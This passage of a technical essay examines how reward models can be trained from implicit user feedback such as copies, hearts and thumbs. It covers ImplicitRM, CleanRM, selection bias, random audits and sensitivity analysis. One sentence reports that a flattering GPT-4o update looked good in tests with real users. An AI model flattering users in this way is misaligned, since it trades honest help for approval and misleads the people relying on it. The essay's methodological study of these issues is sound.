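where each term is 0 or 1. A user acts if they would copy the answer provided they liked it. People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy part of a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it.

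This gives four groups. In the following example, 60% of users are satisfied with an answer and half of all users would act, whether satisfied or not:

| Satisfied? | Would act? | Copies? | Share of all users | Share of those who don't copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% | – |
| Yes | No | No | 30% | 43% |
| No | Yes | No | 20% | 29% |
| No | No | No | 20% | 29% |

The log separates only the users who copied from everyone else. ImplicitRM therefore trains two small networks on top of a fixed language model. One estimates s, the chance that a user is satisfied with a given response, and serves as the reward model. The other estimates a, the chance that the user acts. Training alternates between two steps:

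1. Use the current s and a to calculate how likely each uncopied response is to belong to each of the three silent groups. For example, the chance that the user was satisfied is s(1 − a) / (1 − sa).
2. Treat these probabilities as labels and update both networks. With the numbers in the table, s should move towards 100% for a copied response and 43% for an uncopied one. For a, the labels are 100% and 29%.

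After the update, the method recalculates the groups for the next batch. A model that treats silence as dislike would instead give every uncopied response a satisfaction label of 0%.

### Why a copy rate cannot reveal satisfaction

A copy rate gives the product of s and a, but not either factor. If users copy 30% of answers, perhaps 30% were satisfied and all of them copied, or perhaps 60% were satisfied and half of them copied. Both cases produce the same log, so data from more users would not distinguish them.

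The alternating update cannot decide between them. With s = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the average satisfaction label is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 43% = 60%, so s stays where it is. With s = 0.3 and a = 1, every silent user counts as dissatisfied, the average label is 30%, and again nothing changes. Other starting values end at different points. These are the results for a single kind of answer with a 30% copy rate, if each step replaces s and a with their average labels and leaves out a small smoothing constant in the paper's formula:

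| Starting guess for s and a | Final s | Final a | Predicted copy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 30% |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 30% |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 30% |

The last two rows also show that s and a are interchangeable. The two networks have the same input and structure, and swapping their outputs leaves every predicted copy rate unchanged, so nothing in the training objective makes one measure satisfaction and the other the tendency to act.

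The paper's derivation assumes that satisfaction and acting are independent given the prompt and response. This allows the method to multiply s by a, but separating them requires further information.

A developer could use a feature that affects whether users react but not whether they are satisfied. Suppose users copy the same answers 30% of the time on laptops and 15% of the time on phones, and the device doesn't change how much people like them. Then satisfied laptop users are twice as likely to copy as satisfied phone users. But satisfied users could copy 100% of the time on laptops and 50% on phones, with 30% of users satisfied, or 50% and 25% of the time, with 60% satisfied. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs more information, such as a situation where every satisfied user is known to copy.

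One can also assume particular mathematical shapes for s and a, so that only one pair of curves fits. The result then depends on assumptions that cannot be fully checked against the copy data, and flexible neural networks impose few such restrictions on shape.

The unbiasedness theorem in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* is correct, but it doesn't fill this gap because it assumes the missing information. It states that if the estimated group probabilities are the true ones, the training loss equals, on average, the loss with true satisfaction labels. In the example, the developer must already know that 43% of silent users were satisfied. Anyone who knows that and the copy rate can calculate the overall satisfaction directly, as 30% + 0.7 × 43% = 60%.

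A developer can rank answers without knowing how likely satisfied users are to copy them, as long as that likelihood depends only on the user and the prompt, not on the answer. In that case, an answer with a 30% copy rate satisfies 1.5 times as many people as one with a 20% copy rate. The comparison fails when satisfied users are more likely to copy some answers than others. For example, people may copy a block of code to test it but read an equally good explanation without copying anything.

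### A test of recommender methods on simulated copies

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* also compares its method directly with methods from recommender research. The researchers took three datasets with explicit ratings, turned each rating into a "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" label, and simulated which responses users would copy. They trained reward models on the simulated copies and tested them on the original labels.

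The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. UBPR is a recommender method for implicit feedback, and SelectMix is a general method for noisy labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
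| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| UBPR | 0.104 | 0.414 | 0.628 |
| SelectMix | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets. Plain inverse propensity weighting was worse than no correction on HelpSteer and hardly better on UltraFeedback. The doubly robust method helped on only one dataset, while its stabilised version helped on all three.

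This is weak evidence that propensity methods fail for language models. The weighting and doubly robust methods were made for explicit ratings, and the researchers adapted them by counting every silence as dislike. In the example with a 30% copy rate, 70 of 100 users don't copy, and 30 of those 70 are satisfied. Counting silence as dislike mislabels those 30 users, and no weighting can correct their labels. A developer who knows that half of satisfied users copy should weight only the copies, which gives the correct 30 / 0.5 = 60 satisfied users.

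R² is also lower when predictions are on the wrong scale, even if they rank every answer correctly. Suppose half of all answers are good and a model predicts 0.5 for each good one and 0 for each bad one, because only half of the good answers were copied. Its R² is 0.5, although it ranks every good answer above every bad one. Part of ImplicitRM's advantage may therefore come from a better scale, which matters less for training a policy than how the answers are ranked.

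The simulation is also simpler than the problem that motivated the method. Simulated users have a 100% chance of acting on a good answer and a 50% chance of acting on a bad one, and the paper then randomly adjusts how many good answers are copied. Users never copy bad answers, so the 50% has no effect on the log. Every good answer in a dataset has the same chance of being copied, whether it is a fact or part of a casual chat. The test therefore shows that ImplicitRM can handle satisfied users who stay silent, but it hardly tests whether the method can handle users who react more often to some kinds of answers than to others.

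The paper reports that freezing the network for *a* lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.311 to 0.219, and takes this as evidence that the chances of acting differ between responses. A more likely reason in this simulation is that the frozen network's estimates were wrong.

The researchers varied the share of good answers that were copied from 10% to 90%. ImplicitRM performed best at every rate, but on UltraFeedback its advantage over using no correction shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as copies became more common. Copies may well be that frequent in some products, but hearts and thumbs are much rarer, so the results may not apply to them.

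Finally, the researchers trained policies with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models, for which "satisfied" meant that a response was less harmful. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, was 92.6% with ImplicitRM and 83.8% without a correction. Real users' reactions might not show which responses are less harmful. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

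### Asking a few people directly

If only satisfied users copy, a 30% copy rate is compatible with any satisfaction rate from 30% to 100%. A developer who is confident that between 40% and 80% of satisfied users copy can narrow the range to 37.5% to 75%. To narrow it further, the developer needs some direct measurements of satisfaction.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, make the case for a small set of clean labels, from experts or from several people judging the same response. They treat ordinary feedback as a noisy record of true preferences, with two error rates for each response:

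μ = the chance that a good response is recorded as bad

ν = the chance that a bad response is recorded as good.

They point out that these rates generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone. If the rates are known, the developer can replace each recorded label r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

Counting silence as dislike fits this description. If half of satisfied users copy and nobody else does, then μ = 0.5 and ν = 0. Each copy becomes 1 / 0.5 = 2 and each silence stays at 0. If 30% of users copy, the average is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, or 60%. In this case, the noise correction is the same as inverse propensity weighting.

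The reward model can use a corrected loss in the same way. Let ℓ₁ be its loss if the response is good and ℓ₀ its loss if the response is bad. A copied response then contributes 2ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ and an uncopied one ℓ₀, which gives an average of

0.3 × (2ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + 0.7 × ℓ₀ = 0.6ℓ₁ + 0.4ℓ₀.

This is the loss the developer would get from knowing that 60% of users were satisfied.

CleanRM estimates the error rates with a second network, which it trains before the reward model. It adjusts the rates until the corrected noisy labels resemble the clean labels on similar texts. It measures this resemblance with optimal transport, which matches two sets of examples so that the total distance between matched examples is as small as possible. Two examples are farther apart if their labels differ or if a language model's internal representations of their texts are less similar. A few clean labels can therefore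 help estimate the error rates for many other responses, but only if similar texts have similar error rates.

Pan and colleagues also prove that their corrected loss is unbiased if the error rates are the true ones. ImplicitRM's theorem has a similar condition, but here the clean labels provide some evidence about the rates, though not enough to determine both. For example, if 60% of responses are good and 30% have a positive record, μ = 0.5 and ν = 0 fit, but so do μ = 0.6 and ν = 0.15. A separate theorem therefore uses an additional assumption to recover both rates. For copies, a developer might reasonably set ν to zero, although accidental clicks would make it higher.

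*CausalRM* (2026), by several of the researchers who developed ImplicitRM and CleanRM, also addresses reward modelling from observational user feedback, which comes from ordinary use instead of a controlled experiment. Few users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and some click the wrong one, so this feedback can be both selective and wrong. In principle, a developer can correct for both problems by dividing the noise-corrected loss of each reaction by the chance that the user reacted (the propensity). But the developer would need to know the error rates and propensities, and can't determine either from the thumbs alone.

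The gardening company could obtain clean labels by asking a random sample of users whether an answer helped. Suppose users copy 30% of answers, and all 400 people in the sample reply, with 60% saying yes. The margin of error is about 5 points, so between 46% and 54% of satisfied users copy the answer. The company should ask separately about planting instructions and casual conversation, since an average copy rate of 50% among satisfied users could combine 80% for one with 20% for the other.

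People can ignore this question too. If the company asks 800 people, gets 400 replies, and 240 of those replies are yes, the share of all 800 who are satisfied could be anything from 30% to 80%. Following up with some of the people who didn't reply would help more than collecting another million copies.

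## Testing whether a correction worked

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, which they set aside before training. This reveals overfitting but not selection bias, because the held-out pairs went through the same selection as the training pairs.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 users who are evenly split between a short and a long answer. Of those who prefer the long answer, 150 vote, but only 50 of the others do. However the developer divides these 200 votes, about 75% of the held-out ones will favour the long answer. A corrected reward model that predicts the true 50% then looks worse than an uncorrected one:

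| Predicted preference for the long answer | Average loss on held-out votes | Average loss over all 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (uncorrected) | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 50% (corrected) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A developer who judges corrections by the held-out loss would reject the right one. Marlin and colleagues warn that error on self-selected ratings can be an arbitrarily poor guide to error on the complete data. In their Yahoo experiment, a model that ignored selection fitted its training ratings better when it could sort listeners into more groups, but its error on randomly chosen songs rose slightly.

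Public benchmarks don't solve this problem, because accuracy on their response pairs can be misleading when the current policy writes responses that differ from those in the benchmark (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025).

### Simulated gaps and simulated judges

The weakest useful test starts with data in which every item has a label. Researchers hide some labels according to a rule, apply the correction to the rest and compare the result with the full data. This catches errors in the formula or code and shows whether the method works when labels are missing according to that rule. It can't show that real users' behavior matches the rule. In the simulation used to test ImplicitRM, for example, the rule gave every good answer in a dataset the same chance of being copied.

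Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, built a more lifelike simulation from 3,300 fully rated customer-service dialogues at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Language models played customers with different personalities and estimated how likely they would be to leave a rating. The chance of a response therefore depended on both the dialogue and the customer, but it was a model's estimate, not observed customer behavior. Including some rules for who responds that break the correction's assumptions is useful for seeing how quickly it fails.

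A gold reward model, which stands in for human judges, allows a stronger test because it can label whatever the trained policy writes. Researchers can then check whether correcting for the choice of responses leads to a better policy, as Ackermann and colleagues did for reweighting. But the gold model applies a single set of preferences and labels every comparison it is given, so it is of little use for studying errors that come from who takes part.

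The test should also cover the trained policy, because a better reward model doesn't guarantee a much better policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* checked two rewards against an answer key on the policy's own responses. The better reward's probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, and the other's by 14. But in 57% of the training groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, and in those groups neither reward gave the policy much to learn from.

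### Fresh human comparisons

People can replace the gold model in the final step. The developer trains one policy with the correction and one without, gives both the same new prompts, and asks people to compare the responses without telling them which policy wrote each one. This test measures human preference directly, and it includes responses that did not exist when the original judgments were made.

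A test result holds for the people who judged and the prompts they saw. If the judges are again volunteers, the test may share the bias that the correction was meant to remove. OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o update against the then-current model with real users, and the results looked good.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose 3% of users react to an answer and 90% of those approve. Without further assumptions, true approval lies between

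lowest: 0.03 × 90% = 2.7%, if every silent user disapproves

highest: 2.7% + 97% = 99.7%, if every silent user approves.

Horowitz and Manski (1995) derived bounds of this kind for surveys with non-response. The range is always as wide as the non-response rate, here 97 percentage points, so data from ten million users would not narrow it.

In a randomised audit, the developer draws conversations or pairs with known probabilities and asks people to judge them, instead of leaving users to choose which ones to rate. To learn whether users were satisfied, the developer should ask the users who had those conversations. If some cases are more likely to be selected, inverse propensity weights correct for this, as they do when a developer routes hard pairs to human labellers. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derive the selection probabilities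 that give the most precise model ranking for a fixed budget. Their method assumes that missing labels are missing at random and that every comparison has some chance of being labelled. An audit can be designed to guarantee both, but only if the people asked respond.

With 400 answers from a simple random sample, the margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 4.9 points.

Now suppose the company asks 400 people and only 240 (60%) respond, of whom 192 approve. Based on the replies alone, approval would be 80%, plus or minus 5 points. But the 160 people who didn't respond could all disapprove or all approve, so approval among the 400 could be from 192 / 400 = 48% to 352 / 400 = 88%. Sampling error widens this range to roughly 43% to 91%. As Manski and Tabord-Meehan explain, a random sample with non-response provides no information about the outcomes of those who didn't respond.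 Asking 4,000 people at the same response rate would reduce the sampling error but not the 40-point range caused by non-response.

Suppose the company instead follows up 40 of the 160, chosen at random, and persuades all of them to answer, perhaps by paying them, and 20 approve. The estimate is then

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%, plus or minus about 7 points.

That is less precise than 400 replies would have been, but it no longer depends on a guess about the silent 40%.

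As in the film example, a random sample can also supply the propensities that a correction needs. Marlin and colleagues had 400 listeners rate randomly chosen songs, and used those ratings to estimate how the chance that someone rates a song depends on the score they would give it. The probability was 22.5% for a 5 and 1.4% for a 1. When tested on 5,000 other listeners' ratings of randomly chosen songs, a model using these probabilities was off by an average of 0.71 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.21 for the best model that ignored selection. When the model had to learn the probabilities itself, with only a prior to start from, its error was lower than the uncorrected model's but still far above 0.71. The listeners were not a random sample, since they joined by clicking a link in the radio player.

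A correction that works for one outcome can still fail for another. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared statistical corrections with a randomised experiment on a new software feature. Careful methods recovered the experimental result for a general measure of device performance, but no method did so for a more targeted measure, possibly because an unrecorded factor affected only that outcome.

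### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Where an audit is impossible or incomplete, sensitivity analysis shows how far a conclusion depends on the assumption that missing judgments resemble the recorded ones. The developer lets the chance of reacting depend on satisfaction and finds the point at which the conclusion fails. For approval,

odds among people who react = odds among all users × k,

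where k is the reaction rate of satisfied users divided by that of dissatisfied users. In the example with 3% reacting, the observed odds are 90 / 10 = 9. The conclusion that most users approve fails once k reaches 9, for example if 5.4% of satisfied users react and 0.6% of the others do. With k = 3, true approval is 75%.

A ninefold difference is plausible, since the two probabilities in the Yahoo audit differ by a factor of 16. That factor reflects which songs the station played as well as users' willingness to rate them. With k = 16, only 36% of users would approve.

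Small differences between models are much more fragile. If version 3 of a chatbot gets 90% thumbs-up and version 4 gets 92%, the odds of a thumbs-up are 9 and 11.5. Version 4's lead disappears if its k is 28% higher than version 3's, which could happen if its answers were warmer and prompted a larger share of satisfied users to react.

Researchers often use a standard version called the marginal sensitivity model, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) builds on. A single number, Λ, limits how far hidden causes can change the odds of selection for people with the same recorded traits:

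1/Λ ≤ (odds given recorded and hidden causes) / (odds given recorded causes) ≤ Λ.

When Λ = 1, hidden causes have no effect. In the thumbs example, the break-even Λ is about 5 instead of 9 because the model compares each group with the average user rather than with the other group.

Researchers still have to choose a limit on the hidden influence, and they can use the strength of the recorded causes as a guide. The product-release study assumed a hidden cause stronger than any of its recorded ones, which is cautious, but the real one could be stronger still. In recommendation, a method called Robust Deconfounder trains a model to withstand any hidden influence within a single limit for all users. Li objects that such a limit is too low for users with sparse profiles and too high for those with detailed ones.

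In their 2026 review, *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen and colleagues call for sensitivity analysis, partial identification and explicit models of missing data in preference learning. They describe adapting sensitivity analysis to language model evaluation as a largely open problem. No published study seems to apply sensitivity analysis to missing votes in pairwise preference data, though two come close.

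The customer-service study by Chen and colleagues looks at ratings of single dialogues. A language model labels every dialogue, rated or not, for example by whether the problem was solved. The labels may be inaccurate, because the method only requires that, among equally satisfied customers with the same recorded traits, the label is unrelated to whether the customer leaves a rating.

In the thumbs example, suppose the verdict is "solved" for 80% of the users who approve and 30% of those who disapprove, and for 60% of the silent users. If q is the share of silent users who approve, then

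0.8 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.6, so q = 60%,

and overall approval is 2.7% + 0.97 × 60% ≈ 61%. But if the verdict is "solved" for only 70% of silent users who approve, q becomes 75% and overall approval about 75%. Chen and colleagues therefore also show how the range widens as the assumption weakens.

In their simulation, the worst-case range for the average rating was 2.05 points wide on a five-point scale, and using the verdicts narrowed it to 0.23. The midpoint of the narrower range was off by 0.06 points on average. Plain yes-or-no questions worked best, and verdicts from a model playing the customer were more likely to break the assumption. However, a 2.05-point worst-case range implies that about half of the simulated customers left a rating. At a 3% response rate, the range would be 3.88 points wide, with far fewer ratings to show how the verdicts relate to satisfaction.

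The second study, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), tests the effect of removing real votes instead of adding missing ones. It estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores. Dropping 0.003% of the votes, equivalent to one or two in a dataset of 50,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, and the method doesn't model why people vote. But a lead that depends on so few votes could easily have changed if some of the visitors who left without voting had voted. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust.

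### Three ways to spend the same budget

Before adopting a correction, a developer should compare it with buying new labels. Ackermann and colleagues offer reweighting as an alternative to new human comparisons, but they did not compare the two at equal cost.

The gardening company could run this test with its 4,000 existing votes and a budget for 4,000 more judgments. It also has 15,000 stored pairs from versions 2 and 3 that nobody voted on, so the reweighting group can spend its money on those. The same paid panel labels everything, and the cost of computing weights comes out of the budget.

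| Group | New judgments | Weights on old pairs |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | 4,000 pairs from the current policy | No |
| Reweighting | 4,000 stored pairs | Yes |
| Both | 2,000 from the current policy and 2,000 stored | Yes |
| Control | The same 4,000 stored pairs as the reweighting group | No |

Comparison with the control group separates the effect of the weights from the effect of extra labels and retraining. Each group has its own reward model and then its own policy, both trained from the same starting model. Weights can help merely by slowing training, so a small, separate set of human judgments should determine when training stops in each group. Several training runs per group would show how much the results vary by chance.

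To decide whether the correction worked, the company then draws 1,000 new prompts at random and has people who labelled none of the training pairs compare the finished policies' answers blind. With 1,000 judgments per match-up, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a true win rate of 53% would go undetected about half the time. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) likewise uses the final policy's performance, instead of the reward model's accuracy, to allocate a fixed labelling budget.

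Two papers give some reason to expect the mixed group to do well, though neither tested importance weights. *AIR* (2025) trained on four pairs per instruction in every condition. Pairing one response from the model in training with responses from other models scored 1.38 points higher on benchmarks than using only other models' responses and 2.56 points higher than using only its own. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) also found that mixing helped. On-policy data worked better for reasoning tasks that have a correct answer, and off-policy data worked better for more general tasks, so the company should report results separately by type of question.

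If the reweighting group does no better than the control, the company can drop the weights. If the group trained on new labels clearly does best, the old responses were probably too different from what the policy now writes. If the panel prefers the winning policy but a random audit of users finds no improvement, the company should look at how the panel differs from its users, because all four groups learned from the same panel.
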